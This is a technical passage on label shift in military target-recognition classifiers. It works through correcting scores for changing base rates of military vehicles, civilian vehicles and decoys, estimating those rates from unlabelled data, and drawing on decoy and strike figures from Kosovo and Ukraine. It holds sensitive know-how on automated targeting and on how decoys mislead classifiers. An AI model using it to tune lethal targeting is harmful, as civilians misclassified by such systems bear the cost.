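Suppose pickup trucks look the same whether a farmer or an armed group is using them, and the label depends on the use. (A later section covers the legal meaning of military use.) If 60 percent of the pickups in the training data were labeled military, the best military score for a pickup is 0.60. With the district's class weights of 0.06 for military and 2.70 for civilian vehicles, the correction lowers this score to 0.03.

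That figure is right only by luck. Of 40 pickups in the district, 2 might be in military use (5 percent), or 12 might be (30 percent). If other military vehicles make up the difference, the overall base rates are the same in both cases, and so is the corrected figure. The relevant quantity is the base rate among pickups, which can change independently of the base rate among all vehicles.

*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes conditional probability shift, in which the probability of each label changes given some of the features, here the vehicle type. The remaining features must keep the same distribution for each combination of type and label. One can then apply the usual correction within each type, using that type's own base rates. But if nothing in the image distinguishes a farmer's pickup from a fighter's, the corrected probability for every pickup is just the base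 rate among pickups.

A second kind of observation can help, but only if it depends on the label in the same way everywhere. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) shows how to use such an observation to recover the probability of a label in a new setting from unlabelled data when the process that sets the label has changed. Suppose that in every district a certain sign appears on 60 percent of pickups in military use and 10 percent of other pickups. If 15 percent of one district's pickups show the sign, the share *s* in military use satisfies 0.60*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*) = 0.15, so *s* is 10 percent. Even then, only 40 percent of that district's pickups with the sign are in military use.

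The equation has no solution if the sign is equally common in both groups, and its solution is wrong if civilian drivers start to display the sign. In Goddard and Xiang's tests on simulated data and on measurements from a controllable optical apparatus, their method did better than the methods they compared it with.

The labelling rule can also change. If a headquarters starts to count every pickup parked at a checkpoint as military, the labels change even though the vehicles and how people use them stay the same. González and colleagues call this concept shift and know of no method for estimating base rates that handles it. They expect any solution to involve teaching the model the new rule after the change, possibly with new labelled examples.

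### Checking the assumption in the field

The most direct check is to determine the true class of some objects in the new setting and compare the rows of their confusion matrix with those from the original test. In the tractor district, the classifier would flag about 9 of 100 known civilian vehicles instead of 2, a large enough difference to notice. Camouflage would lower recall, but measuring recall requires known military vehicles under field conditions, which are much harder to get than known civilian vehicles.

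Unlabelled images can sometimes disprove the label shift assumption, but they cannot confirm it. Under label shift, the share of objects the classifier flags must lie between its lowest and highest rates for any one class, here 2 and 90 percent, whatever the mix. If it flagged 1 percent of several thousand objects, no set of base rates could explain the result, so either the appearance of some class would have changed or the test rates would have been wrong. But in all five rows of the table the share flagged is between 3 and 11 percent, so this check would not catch any of the four failures.

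More refined checks have the same limit. González and colleagues conclude that no general method reliably identifies which type of shift a system has encountered. Garg and colleagues study relaxed label shift, in which base rates may change freely but the distribution of inputs within each class may change only by a small, bounded amount. They note that this bound is hard to verify with a finite number of examples.

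### What happens to estimated base rates

When nobody can count the objects of each class in a new place, people estimate the base rates from the classifier's output on unlabelled objects. Most methods for this assume label shift, and González and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. They used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, classed as positive or negative. For each run they trained a classifier on 5,000 reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500.

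The table gives the average error in percentage points for three of the six methods compared, when half of the training reviews were positive. Counting takes the share of reviews that the classifier labels positive, and averaging takes the mean of its scores. The method of Saerens and colleagues alternates between estimating the base rates and correcting the scores until the two agree.

| Conditions | Counting | Averaging | Saerens and colleagues |
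|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix of products, 50% positive in use | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Same mix of products, 75% positive in use | 6.8 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| Trained on electronics, used on books, 50% positive | 10.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| Trained on electronics, used on books, 75% positive | 23.1 | 21.3 | 23.6 |
| Trained on books, used on electronics, 50% positive | 7.0 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| Trained on books, used on electronics, 75% positive | 6.6 | 10.7 | 8.6 |

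The second row is pure label shift, and the method designed for it does far better than the others. In the third row the share of positive reviews did not change, but the same method was wrong by 20 points. It treats any change in the scores as a change in base rates, so it wrongly estimates a shift when only the wording of the reviews changes. The method kept most of its advantage when the change of product was smaller. When the share of book reviews differed by 50 points between training and use, and 75 percent of the reviews in use were positive, its average error was 2 to 3 points, compared with about 11 for averaging. An estimate can therefore still be useful after a moderate change in appearance.

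González and colleagues also simulated a change within a class. Two thirds of the positive training reviews were about books, and the researchers varied the share of positives in use by adding or removing only positive book reviews. The methods that correct for label shift became less accurate than they were under pure label shift. Counting and averaging became more accurate, but only by accident, because two errors partly cancelled. When positive reviews were rare in use, these two methods tended to overestimate their share, but most of the remaining positives were about electronics, which the classifier was more likely to miss.

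One experiment changed the meaning of a label by moving the number of stars above which a review counts as positive. Every method did worse the further this threshold moved. When the base rate also changed, a crude method sometimes improved because its usual bias offset the effect of the new threshold. A good result in one new setting is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in another.

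*RLSbench* tested relaxed label shift on a much larger scale. Garg and colleagues took 14 collections of images, text and tables whose training and test data already differed in natural ways, such as satellite images from different regions and years. They resampled the test data to change the class proportions, which gave 560 pairs of training and test data, and trained more than 30,000 models. Many of the models used domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled examples to adjust a classifier to a new setting.

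When the proportions changed severely, nearly all the popular adaptation methods without a correction for base rates did worse than a classifier with no adaptation. Garg and colleagues then balanced the classes during training, using the classifier's own guesses as labels for the new data, and reweighted the final scores with estimated base rates. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the proportions changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when they stayed the same. So the correction for label shift can help even when its assumption is only roughly true. But accuracy does not measure whether the probabilities are right, and the results were still worse than the true base rates would have given. How well the estimates worked also depended on how the appearance had changed, and Garg and colleagues had no mathematical explanation for this.

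Newer tests address only part of this problem. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports a new estimator that consistently beat the method of Saerens and colleagues on handwritten digits and small photographs, but it assumes that each class looks the same in the training and test data. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) includes a test of relaxed label shift. The researchers considered using two photograph collections from different periods, but judged that these might differ by more than the relaxed assumption allows. They instead altered the test images by controlled amounts, which kept the changes in appearance within chosen limits that would not apply in a war.

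## How common military vehicles, civilian objects and decoys are

The correction requires each class's base rate in the conditions of use, which is its share of the objects that reach the classifier. This can differ from its share of all objects in the area. In the worked example, 2 percent of the 1,000 objects in a district were military vehicles, but a camera above the district's market might record only civilian traffic, and one above a barracks gate mostly army trucks.

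### The population that reaches the classifier

A radar, an intelligence report or a boundary on a map often narrows down the objects in an area before a classifier is applied, and the base rates among the remaining objects differ from those in the whole area. The table uses invented figures for four populations in the same district. The earlier sensor in the last row passes on 80 percent of military vehicles, 5 percent of civilian vehicles and 60 percent of decoys. The right-hand column shows the results for the classifier from the worked example, which flags 90 percent of military vehicles, 2 percent of civilian vehicles and 10 percent of decoys.

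| Population | Military / civilian / decoy | Military share | Share of flags that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in one camera's view of a market town | 1 / 197 / 2 | 0.5% | 18% |
| Every object in the district | 20 / 900 / 80 | 2% | 41% |
| Objects inside a line drawn around a forest | 12 / 60 / 48 | 10% | 64% |
| Objects that an earlier sensor singled out | 16 / 45 / 48 | 15% | 72% |

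Preselection raises the military share when the earlier step passes on military vehicles at a higher rate than civilian ones, and this makes the classifier's flags more reliable. But it also raises the share of decoys, here from 8 to 44 percent, because a sensor that looks for military features also picks out objects that imitate them.

The base rates change when a classifier is used at a different point in this chain, even if nothing in the district changes. Suppose engineers calibrate it on the sensor's short list, where a flag has a 72 percent chance of being right, and a headquarters later runs it on every object in the district. The display would still show 72 percent, but the true figure would be 41 percent. The class weights for moving from the short list to the whole district are 0.14 for military vehicles, 2.18 for civilian vehicles and 0.18 for decoys.

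The right-hand column also assumes that, within each class, objects on the short list look the same to the classifier as those left off it. This is plausible if the list comes from something unrelated to the image, such as a tip about a location, but it fails if both steps respond to the same features. In the extreme case, the short list consists of the classifier's own flags in the district, which are 41 percent military. Running the same classifier on them again flags all of them, so the share stays at 41 percent. Someone who entered 41 percent as the new base rate and kept the old flag rates would wrongly get 93 percent by counting the same evidence twice. To avoid this, testers have to measure the classifier's flag rates on objects that have already passed the earlier step.

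Some cues are more likely to lead pilots to civilian vehicles. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes flying an A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo on 8 April 1999. An airborne radar system detected movement and reported 50 vehicles, which turned out to be a refugee convoy. The same system then relayed a drone's sighting of a tank and two armoured personnel carriers, and Haun found three armoured vehicles there. He writes that Serbian forces adapted to the aircraft overhead by moving at night, under cloud or in civilian vehicles, so on clear days searching for movement may even have lowered the share of recognizable military vehicles among those found.

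The mix of objects that a sensor detects can also differ from the mix on the ground. In December 2026 Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons standing in plain view near well-hidden real ones. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He gave no counts, but if an area held 20 real vehicles and 20 decoys, and a sensor found 8 of the real vehicles and all of the decoys, real vehicles would make up 50 percent of the objects on the ground and 29 percent of those detected. A classifier that scores each image separately would also score the same decoy ten times if ten flights photographed it.

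### What the training collections contain

Base rates in training are much easier to find than those in use, because researchers publish the number of images they train on. A table in *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images* (2022) lists 2,747 MSTAR training images. Four types of armoured personnel carrier account for 37 percent of them and two types of tank for 19 percent. A self-propelled gun (which the paper's text calls a rocket launcher), an air-defence vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer account for 11 percent each.

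According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), General Wesley Clark, who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, estimated that Yugoslavia had 350 tanks, 450 armoured personnel carriers and 750 artillery pieces in Kosovo in 1999. Artillery made up 48 percent of that total, compared with 16 percent of the same three kinds of equipment in MSTAR. The class weight for artillery, which is the ratio of these shares, is therefore about 3, while the weight for personnel carriers is about 0.5. If a classifier trained on MSTAR's mix rated the two as equally likely, correcting for the Kosovo mix would give odds of nearly 6 to 1 for artillery. The comparison is rough, because Clark's artillery probably includes towed guns and mortars, which look very different from MSTAR's single self-propelled gun.

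The ten MSTAR types include no civilian class. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) notes that MSTAR has separate images of clutter (ground without target vehicles) and of confusers (objects outside the ten types that a classifier might mistake for them). A classifier trained only on the ten types learns a military base rate of 100 percent, so the formula has no class weight for civilian objects. Trucks and bulldozers, which civilians also use, make up 22 percent of the training images. All the trucks in the ten classes are military, but in most districts few trucks are military.

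Even within MSTAR, the proportions depend on which images researchers select. *Sparse Signal Models for Data Augmentation in Deep Learning ATR* (2020) calls the complete set "highly imbalanced" and uses a balanced subset instead. Shaya trained on 3,671 images of the same ten types, 924 more than in the table above.

ATRNet-STAR has the opposite gap, because all 40 of its vehicle types are civilian. Shaya counts 13 types of car, 8 of bus or van, 15 of truck and 4 of special vehicle, so trucks have more types than cars, although cars outnumber trucks on most roads. About three quarters of the 97,375 images come from the urban and factory scenes. The bare-soil and woodland scenes contain only 11 of the 40 types. A type that makes up about one in 40 images overall can therefore make up one in 11 in a scene, or be missing from it, so the choice of reference population also matters within a training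 set.

In a dataset that was not deliberately balanced, a class may be rare only because it is hard to photograph. Zhang, Luo and Li (2024) note in *Energy Score-based Pseudo-Label Filtering and Adaptive Loss* that some military targets are well camouflaged and mobile, which makes images of them hard to acquire in wartime. A type of target could therefore be scarce in the training data but common in the field.

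### The geophone study

In *Semi-Supervised Learning of Class Balance under Class-Prior Change by Distribution Matching*, Marthinus du Plessis and Masashi Sugiyama used vehicle recordings from geophones, sensors that pick up ground vibration. Each example consisted of 50 numbers computed from a recording. They tested on 100 examples at a time and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

If the three classes are equally common in training but make up 60, 10 and 30 percent of the test data, the class weights are 1.8, 0.3 and 0.9. The first two classes are vehicle types, so an example that the classifier scores evenly between them has odds of 6 to 1 in favour of the first. The study's main aim was to estimate the new base rates without labels, which a later section covers.

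Du Plessis and Sugiyama call a change in base rates inevitable, but they give no counts to show how much traffic changes between day and night, and they chose the test mix themselves. The share of noise depends even more on how one defines the population. A geophone beside an empty road records noise nearly all the time, so noise would make up far more than 30 percent of the inputs to a classifier that runs continuously, and a smaller share if the classifier runs only when the vibration exceeds some level.

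### Decoys in Kosovo, 1999

The most detailed public figures on decoys come from NATO's review of its air campaign against Yugoslav forces in Kosovo. *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) reports the results for 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators found 26 destroyed vehicles on site and accepted another 67 strikes on other evidence. They attributed 19 claims to duplicate reports and 9 to decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60.

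Without the duplicates, there were 162 claims. Decoys account for 6 percent of these claims if none of the 60 unconfirmed strikes hit a decoy, and 43 percent if all of them did. The true share is probably well below 43 percent, since some of the 60 must have been misses or hits on real vehicles whose wrecks the Yugoslav army removed.

The 67 accepted strikes may also include decoys. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a strike counted as successful if one other source supported the aircrew's report. That source could be cockpit video, in which a decoy that fooled the pilot might look just as real. The magazine reports 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes on all kinds of mobile equipment, or 2 percent. Rebecca Grant, who wrote the article, had worked as a consultant to the US Air Force on the analysis of this campaign, and she was defending NATO's figures against the charge that the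 Air Force had inflated them.

Other accounts suggest more decoys but give less careful counts. The Los Angeles Times (July 1999) wrote that "many" of the supposedly damaged tanks were decoys. The Independent reported that an internal Air Force document, leaked to Newsweek, listed 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had confirmed at the end of the war. Grant replies that the document was a working draft by the team that surveyed the sites, and that the team arrived after the Yugoslav army had had time to remove damaged vehicles. Nobody established the true class of most of the objects that pilots reported hitting.

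Even an exact count would give the share of decoys among the objects pilots attacked, not among those they saw. Estimating the second share requires the rates at which pilots attacked the real vehicles and the decoys they saw, and no source gives these rates. If pilots attacked 90 percent of the real vehicles they saw, the 93 confirmed hits imply that they saw about 103. If they attacked 10 percent of the decoys they saw, the 9 decoys imply about 90, or nearly one for every real vehicle. If they attacked half of the decoys, they saw only about 18.

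Haun saw the number of decoys grow as the war went on but gives no figure. When he returned in 2010 to check six of his strike sites, unexploded munitions kept him away from areas off the main roads where the Serbs had placed many of their decoys. Estimates of the number of real tanks in Kosovo varied. Haun says the first claims were based on 300, Clark estimated 350 and the Los Angeles Times reported 400.

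### Decoys in Ukraine

Public figures for Ukraine measure trade, production or losses, and none gives the number of decoys in a particular area. The largest is 120 million dollars, from UA.News' *Rosja zakupiła w Chinach nadmuchiwane makiety sprzętu wojskowego za 120 mln dolarów*, which summarizes a report in The Telegraph. The headline presents this as the price of inflatable models of military equipment that Russia bought from China, but the text gives it as the approximate value of goods Russia has imported since the start of the full-scale invasion under a customs code that makers of such models use. The code may cover other goods too. Even if it covered only models, the sum would buy 120,000 at 1,000 dollars each but only 6,000 at 20,000 dollars each. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, writes that China is delivering more and more of them, but this statement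 does not include a quantity.

The figures for Ukrainian decoys come from their makers. Ukrinform's *Russia destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian decoy weapons* relays a CNN report that cites a spokesman for the manufacturer Metinvest. According to RBC-Ukraine, he says the military gives the company the wreckage after each hit. This is better evidence than a guess, but it covers only one company's products, leaves out decoys that are still standing and comes from someone who regards every destroyed decoy as a success. In the BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*, a volunteer group says that it alone has made about 160 models of one type of howitzer. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that some units build their own decoys, small workshops make more and foreign firms sell others, so a central count is unlikely to exist.

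Ukrinform's *AP*, a summary of an Associated Press report, cites an estimate by Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronics expert, that unarmed decoys make up more than half of the drones sent against Ukraine. It says the decoys look the same on radar as armed drones. If so, a radar operator could judge only by the base rate, as with the look-alike pickup trucks.

This is one expert's estimate, and it concerns drones, so it is weak evidence about dummy tanks. Decoys and armed drones also overlap, since The Washington Times (2024) reported that some decoys carry up to 5 kilograms of explosive. ABC News' *Operation False Target*, drawing on the same Associated Press reporting, says that less than 6 percent of the drones hit a discernible target. That is not the share of armed drones, because most of the others crashed, were shot down or lost their way to jamming, and many of those may have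 been armed.

### Civilian traffic near the front

Figures on civilian vehicles are scarcer still, although they matter most for the worked example, where 90 percent of the objects are civilian vehicles. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organization, cites one Ukrainian serviceman's statement that Russian forces hit two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on a highway near Pokrovsk. His statement does not show how many vehicles used the road or how many of them were civilian. The institute also cites Beskrestnov, who attributes to an unnamed medical facility the claim that drone attacks along highways cause 70 percent of the injuries to Ukrainian soldiers and civilians in that area. That figure is a share of injuries, not of vehicles, and it combines soldiers and civilians.

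UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reports that Ukrainian forces have stepped up attacks on trucks and fuel tankers on the highway to Crimea since May 2026. The road passes through four occupied cities, so it presumably carries many civilian vehicles, but the report gives no count.

In the district, this uncertainty would have a large effect. Military vehicles would make up 56 percent of the classifier's flags if there were 300 civilian vehicles instead of 900, and 23 percent if there were 2,700. Traffic counts from before a war would not reliably give the wartime number, because people flee, roads close and relief convoys arrive. Haun also saw Serbian troops take civilian vehicles and drive them from village to village, so a count of cars would have included some that soldiers were using.

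### A base rate that an opponent chooses

The opponent partly decides how many decoys there are, and may base that decision on how well earlier decoys worked. *Washington Post* (2022), the Kyiv Independent's summary of that newspaper's report, cites an anonymous Ukrainian official who said that wooden replicas of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Ukraine then expanded production. The official had an interest in presenting the replicas as a success, but building more decoys is a typical response when an observer mistakes them for real targets.

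Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (November 2026) reported that Russian forces had begun setting up imitation fire-team positions along roads in occupied territory. UNN, which relays a Moscow Times report based on Russian and Ukrainian monitoring channels, describes pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns. UNN considers the decoys a likely response to drones that identify targets by machine vision, and says there is no reliable data on their effect. Neither outlet reports how many decoys there are.

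The correction works the same way whoever sets the base rate, but it requires the new value. If the opponent in the district increased the number of decoys from 80 to 240, the classifier would flag 24 of them instead of 8, and the share of flagged objects that are military vehicles would fall from 41 to 30 percent. With the old base rates, the formula would still give 41 percent.

Past strike records are a poor guide to the new military share, because they can count decoys as military vehicles. The Washington Post report suggested that destroyed replicas might partly explain why Russia claimed to have destroyed so many Western rocket launchers. If an army calculated base rates from such claims, its estimate of the military share could rise just as the opponent was adding decoys.

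## Estimating the new base rates from unlabelled observations

In the worked example, the classifier flagged 44 of the district's 1,000 objects. These include civilian vehicles and decoys, so 44 is not the number of military vehicles. Tests before deployment measured how often the classifier flags each class, and under label shift those rates still hold in the district. One can therefore estimate the mix of objects from the classifier's outputs without knowing any object's true class.

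### Inverting the confusion matrix

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) call their version of this idea black box shift estimation because it uses only the classifier's outputs. After submitting the paper, they learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966, in work comparing a screening test with a more reliable one.

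The calculation requires the rates for all three classes. In the table below, each column is a true class except the last, which gives the share of the district's objects that the classifier assigned to each class. The figures are invented, and the first row repeats the flag rates from the worked example.

| Assigned class | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Decoys | All objects in the district |
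|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicle | 90% | 2% | 10% | 4.4% |
| Civilian vehicle | 5% | 93% | 10% | 84.6% |
| Decoy | 5% | 5% | 80% | 11.0% |

Let *m*, *c* and *d* be the unknown base rates of military vehicles, civilian vehicles and decoys. Each row then gives one equation:

0.90*m* + 0.02*c* + 0.10*d* = 0.044

0.05*m* + 0.93*c* + 0.10*d* = 0.846

0.05*m* + 0.05*c* + 0.80*d* = 0.110

The only solution is *m* = 2 percent, *c* = 90 percent and *d* = 8 percent, which are the district's true base rates. Solving such a system is equivalent to inverting the confusion matrix.

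The method of Lipton and colleagues requires that label shift holds, that the training data contain every class that occurs in use, and that the equations have a single solution. There is no single solution if the classifier treats two classes identically, because their columns in the table are then the same. The classifier does not have to be accurate or calibrated. If it wrongly flags many civilian vehicles, these errors appear in the table, and the equations correct for them.

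The same reasoning gives a test for whether the base rates have changed. Under these conditions, the share of objects the classifier assigns to each class stays the same only if the base rates do. The classifier flagged 34 percent of objects in training conditions, so the 4.4 percent it flagged in the district is clear evidence of a change. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting a classifier only when such a test indicates a shift, since an unnecessary correction can make it worse.

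### How many objects the estimate needs

The equations returned exactly 2 percent because the observed shares were exact. In a real sample these shares vary by chance. Solving the equations for *m* gives:

*m* = 1.12 × (share assigned military) − 0.017 × (share assigned civilian) − 0.138 × (share assigned decoy)

Each object contributes 1.12, −0.017 or −0.138, and the estimate is the average of these contributions. In the district, their standard deviation is 0.24. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is 0.24 divided by the square root of the number of objects, or about 1.7 percentage points for 200 independent objects and 0.8 points for 1,000. Counting the military vehicles among 1,000 objects of known class would give a standard error of 0.4 points, so one labelled object is about as informative as three unlabelled ones here.

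An error of 1.7 points is large when the true value is 2 percent. If the estimate came out at 0.3 or 3.7 percent, with the other two classes in their true proportions, the correction would give a flagged object a 9 or 57 percent chance of being a military vehicle, when the true chance is 41 percent. With 1,000 objects, the corresponding range is 29 to 49 percent. Even the rough estimates are closer to the true chance than the uncorrected 88 percent. In experiments where Heiser and colleagues knew the class proportions only approximately, adjusting the scores often still reduced the loss, depending on the size of the shift and the precision of the proportions.

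Collecting more unlabelled objects does not correct errors in the confusion matrix. If the classifier flags 3 percent of civilian vehicles but the measured rate is 2 percent, the estimated military share in the district will be about 3 percent, regardless of sample size. When the rate of 2 percent comes from a test on 100 civilian vehicles, its standard error is 1.4 points, and nearly all of that error carries over to the estimate of the military share.

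The estimate also becomes less precise when two classes look alike. Suppose the classifier assigned 70 percent of decoys to the military class, 5 percent to the civilian class and 25 percent to the decoy class. The equations would still have one solution, but the standard error from 1,000 objects would be 3.3 points. Reducing it to 0.8 points would take about 19,000 objects.

Lipton and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error. The bound shrinks as the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples grow, increases with the size of the class weights, and becomes infinite if the classifier cannot tell two classes apart. They conclude that anyone who can choose the training mix but does not know the future one should use equal numbers of each class. Balanced training makes the new base rates easier to estimate, even though the classifier's scores are then based on the wrong ones.

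### Negative shares

Suppose the classifier labels 5 of 200 objects sampled from the district as military, 171 as civilian and 24 as decoys. The equations then give an estimated military share of −0.3 percent, because the classifier's known errors on civilian vehicles and decoys would alone produce about 5.5 military labels. With the district's true base rates, about one in nine samples of this size gives a negative estimate.

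Sipka and colleagues found negative estimates to be common in practice. In their example, a classifier recognizes each of two classes 80 percent of the time. If it assigns every object in a sample to the first class, the equations give shares of 133 and −33 percent.

Lipton and colleagues replace negative class weights with zero, because their correction retrains the classifier on weighted examples and a negative weight would reward it for getting examples wrong. If the confusion matrix is too close to singular for reliable estimates, they set every weight to one, which leaves the classifier uncorrected. Regularized learning under label shift, a later method by Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, adds a penalty for class weights far from one. This makes estimates from small samples more stable but pulls them towards the training mix. In the district, it would tend to pull the estimated military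 share up from 2 percent towards 33.

Sipka and colleagues instead consider only shares that are zero or more and add up to one, and choose those that make the observed counts most probable. For the sample of 200, this gives 0, 91 and 9 percent. In one of their tests, they trained a classifier on ImageNet photographs with very uneven class sizes and used it on an even mix. Its accuracy was 34.3 percent without correction, 19.0 percent with plain inversion and 33.6 percent with the restricted search. Using the classifier's full scores instead of its final choices raised accuracy to 35.9 percent, while correcting with the true base rates gave 37.3 percent.

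If military vehicles are present, a share of exactly zero is a bad estimate. It gives the class a weight of zero, so the correction assigns every object a zero probability of being a military vehicle, whatever its image looks like.

### Expectation-maximisation

Inversion uses only the class the classifier assigns, so it treats a flag with a score of 0.55 the same as one with a score of 0.99. The method Saerens and colleagues published in 2002 uses the scores themselves. It is a form of expectation-maximisation, a general procedure that alternates between guessing missing information and updating an estimate.

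*Semi-Supervised Learning of Class Balance under Class-Prior Change by Distribution Matching* describes a method for estimating the new base rates. The method starts with the training base rates as its estimate, corrects every object's scores with the current estimate, then averages the corrected scores for each class to get the next estimate. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

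In the worked example, suppose the classifier gives the same scores to all objects that it assigns to the same class. For military, civilian vehicle and decoy in that order, these are 0.88, 0.02 and 0.10 for objects it flags as military, 0.05, 0.86 and 0.09 for those it assigns to the civilian class, and 0.06, 0.06 and 0.89 for those it assigns to the decoy class. The estimated base rates then develop as follows:

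| Pass | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 73.5% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 84.7% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 87.8% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 89.5% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 90.0% | 8.0% |

The first pass averages the original scores. This overstates the military share more than fourfold, because the scores are still based on a mix of one third each. But the estimate is much closer to the true mix than one third each is, so the next correction is more accurate, and the one after that improves on it.

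Du Plessis and Sugiyama showed that the procedure is a way of matching distributions. Under label shift, the images from the district are a blend of the military, civilian and decoy images seen in training, in unknown proportions. The procedure finds the proportions whose blend is closest to the district's images, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In practice, it chooses the class weights that maximize the average, over all unlabelled objects, of:

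log (the sum over classes of w(class) × p(class | image))

The weights cannot be negative and must correspond to class shares that add up to one. Saerens and colleagues had shown only that the procedure reaches a local optimum, which might not be the best solution overall. Du Plessis and Sugiyama pointed out that any local optimum of this problem is also the best solution overall, so the starting point does not matter as long as no class starts at zero.

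### Why the scores must be calibrated

The matching argument depends on the classifier's scores being true probabilities under training conditions. If they are wrong, the procedure converges to the wrong base rates, and more data does not correct the error.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, an earlier paper by the first author of *RLSbench*, give a simple case with two classes that are equally common in training. Suppose the classifier picks the right class 84 percent of the time for both, but always reports 95 percent confidence. If the first class makes up 10 percent of objects in use, the procedure estimates about 20 percent. If the classifier always reports 75 percent, the estimate is zero. The formula for the error in the estimated share is:

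(1 − 2*a*) × (reported confidence − true accuracy) ÷ (2 × reported confidence − 1)

Here *a* is the true share of the first class in use, and any result below zero or above one has to be cut off at that limit. When *a* is 50 percent, the mix is the same as in training and the error disappears. Poor calibration therefore affects the estimate little in a test on the training mix, and more the further the new mix is from it.

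Garg and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right base rates, given enough data, if the classifier is fully calibrated and its outputs differ between classes in the way that inversion also requires. Full calibration means, for example, that among objects scored 0.60 for military vehicle, 0.38 for civilian vehicle and 0.02 for decoy, the classes occur in those proportions. Checking each class's score separately is not enough. Of all objects with a military score of 0.60, 60 percent could be military vehicles even if the classifier confused the civilian and decoy probabilities for some of them, and the correction multiplies those two probabilities by very different class weights.

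Neural networks usually need to be calibrated on labelled examples not used in training. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar proposed temperature scaling with a separate constant added to the network's raw score for each class. Garg and colleagues found that expectation-maximisation did worse than inversion on an uncalibrated network's scores, but clearly better after this calibration.

The calibration step can reduce accuracy. In the ImageNet test by Sipka and colleagues, where some classes had few training images, expectation-maximisation gave 34.6 percent accuracy without calibration and 27.3 percent with it. They suggest that the separate constants may fit chance errors in the calibration examples. Calibrating all classes requires enough labelled examples of each, which are hard to get for rare military vehicles and new decoys.

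### Adding prior knowledge about the mix

Some methods combine the unlabelled data with an assumption about which mixes are likely, usually expressed as a Dirichlet distribution. This distribution assigns a probability to every possible set of shares and has one parameter per class. In expectation-maximisation, it works like adding imaginary objects to the sample. A parameter of 3 for each class adds two objects per class. If the corrected scores of 200 objects add up to 4 military vehicles, the next estimate of the military share is 6 out of 206, or 2.9 percent, instead of 2 percent. With 1,000 objects and the same corrected share, the estimate would be 2.2 percent.

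Sipka and colleagues tested this with a parameter of 3 for every class, which favours even mixes. On the evenly mixed ImageNet photographs, this setting raised the accuracy of their best method from 35.9 to 36.6 percent. But when they trained on an even mix of photographs of places and tested on a very uneven one, it lowered accuracy from 82.0 to 73.3 percent. The district, with 90 percent civilian vehicles, is more like the second case.

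Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, update the parameters on each pass along with the shares, so the expected mix adapts to the data instead of being fixed in advance. On two collections of photographs with many classes, they report a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the estimated and true shares up to 40 percent lower than with the best earlier methods.

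A prior can also cover the confusion matrix. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) uses one because a small labelled test set gives a poor estimate of the matrix. The method links similar classes, so that examples of one help to estimate the others. The paper reports better estimates than the methods it compares against on several datasets. Because the method also links the classes' shares, it might be unsuitable if it treated decoys and military vehicles as similar. They can look alike but differ in number, and the district has four times as many decoys as military vehicles.

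### LEIP

LEIP, short for label shift estimation with incremental prior update, is the new estimator mentioned in the section on changes that are not pure label shift. It replaces the repeated averaging with a single pass through the objects and a final recount. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* assumes that the classifier is accurate and gives most objects a high top score. The method has four steps:

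1. Find the lowest recall of any class in the labelled test. In the table above, this is 80 percent, for decoys. Take that percentage of the new objects, choosing those with the highest top scores, and assign each to its top class.
2. Use the resulting shares as the first estimate of the base rates.
3. Go through the remaining objects in order of confidence, starting with the highest. For each one, correct the scores with the current estimate, assign the object to its new top class and update the estimate.
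4. Correct the original scores of all objects with the resulting shares, assign each object to its top class again and count.

The classifier's lowest recall for any class is also its lowest possible accuracy under any mix, which occurs when every object belongs to that class. The researchers argue that this makes the first group almost free of errors. LEIP requires only that the top class be right after each correction, a weaker requirement than full calibration.

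LEIP could have trouble in the district, however, because it counts each object entirely in one class, and a flagged object there is as likely to be a civilian vehicle as a military one. If all 44 flagged objects had the same scores, LEIP would put them all in the same class, giving a military share of 4.4 percent or zero. Expectation-maximisation would divide them according to their probabilities. If LEIP assigned no object in its first group to the military class, the military share would start at zero and stay there, because every later correction multiplies by it.

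### How the methods compare

The only comparison with military vehicles is the geophone test described earlier. Du Plessis and Sugiyama compared the procedure of Saerens and colleagues with three methods that match distributions more directly. All of them improved with more training examples. The most accurate one, which estimated the ratio between two distributions without estimating either, also led to the fewest classification errors.

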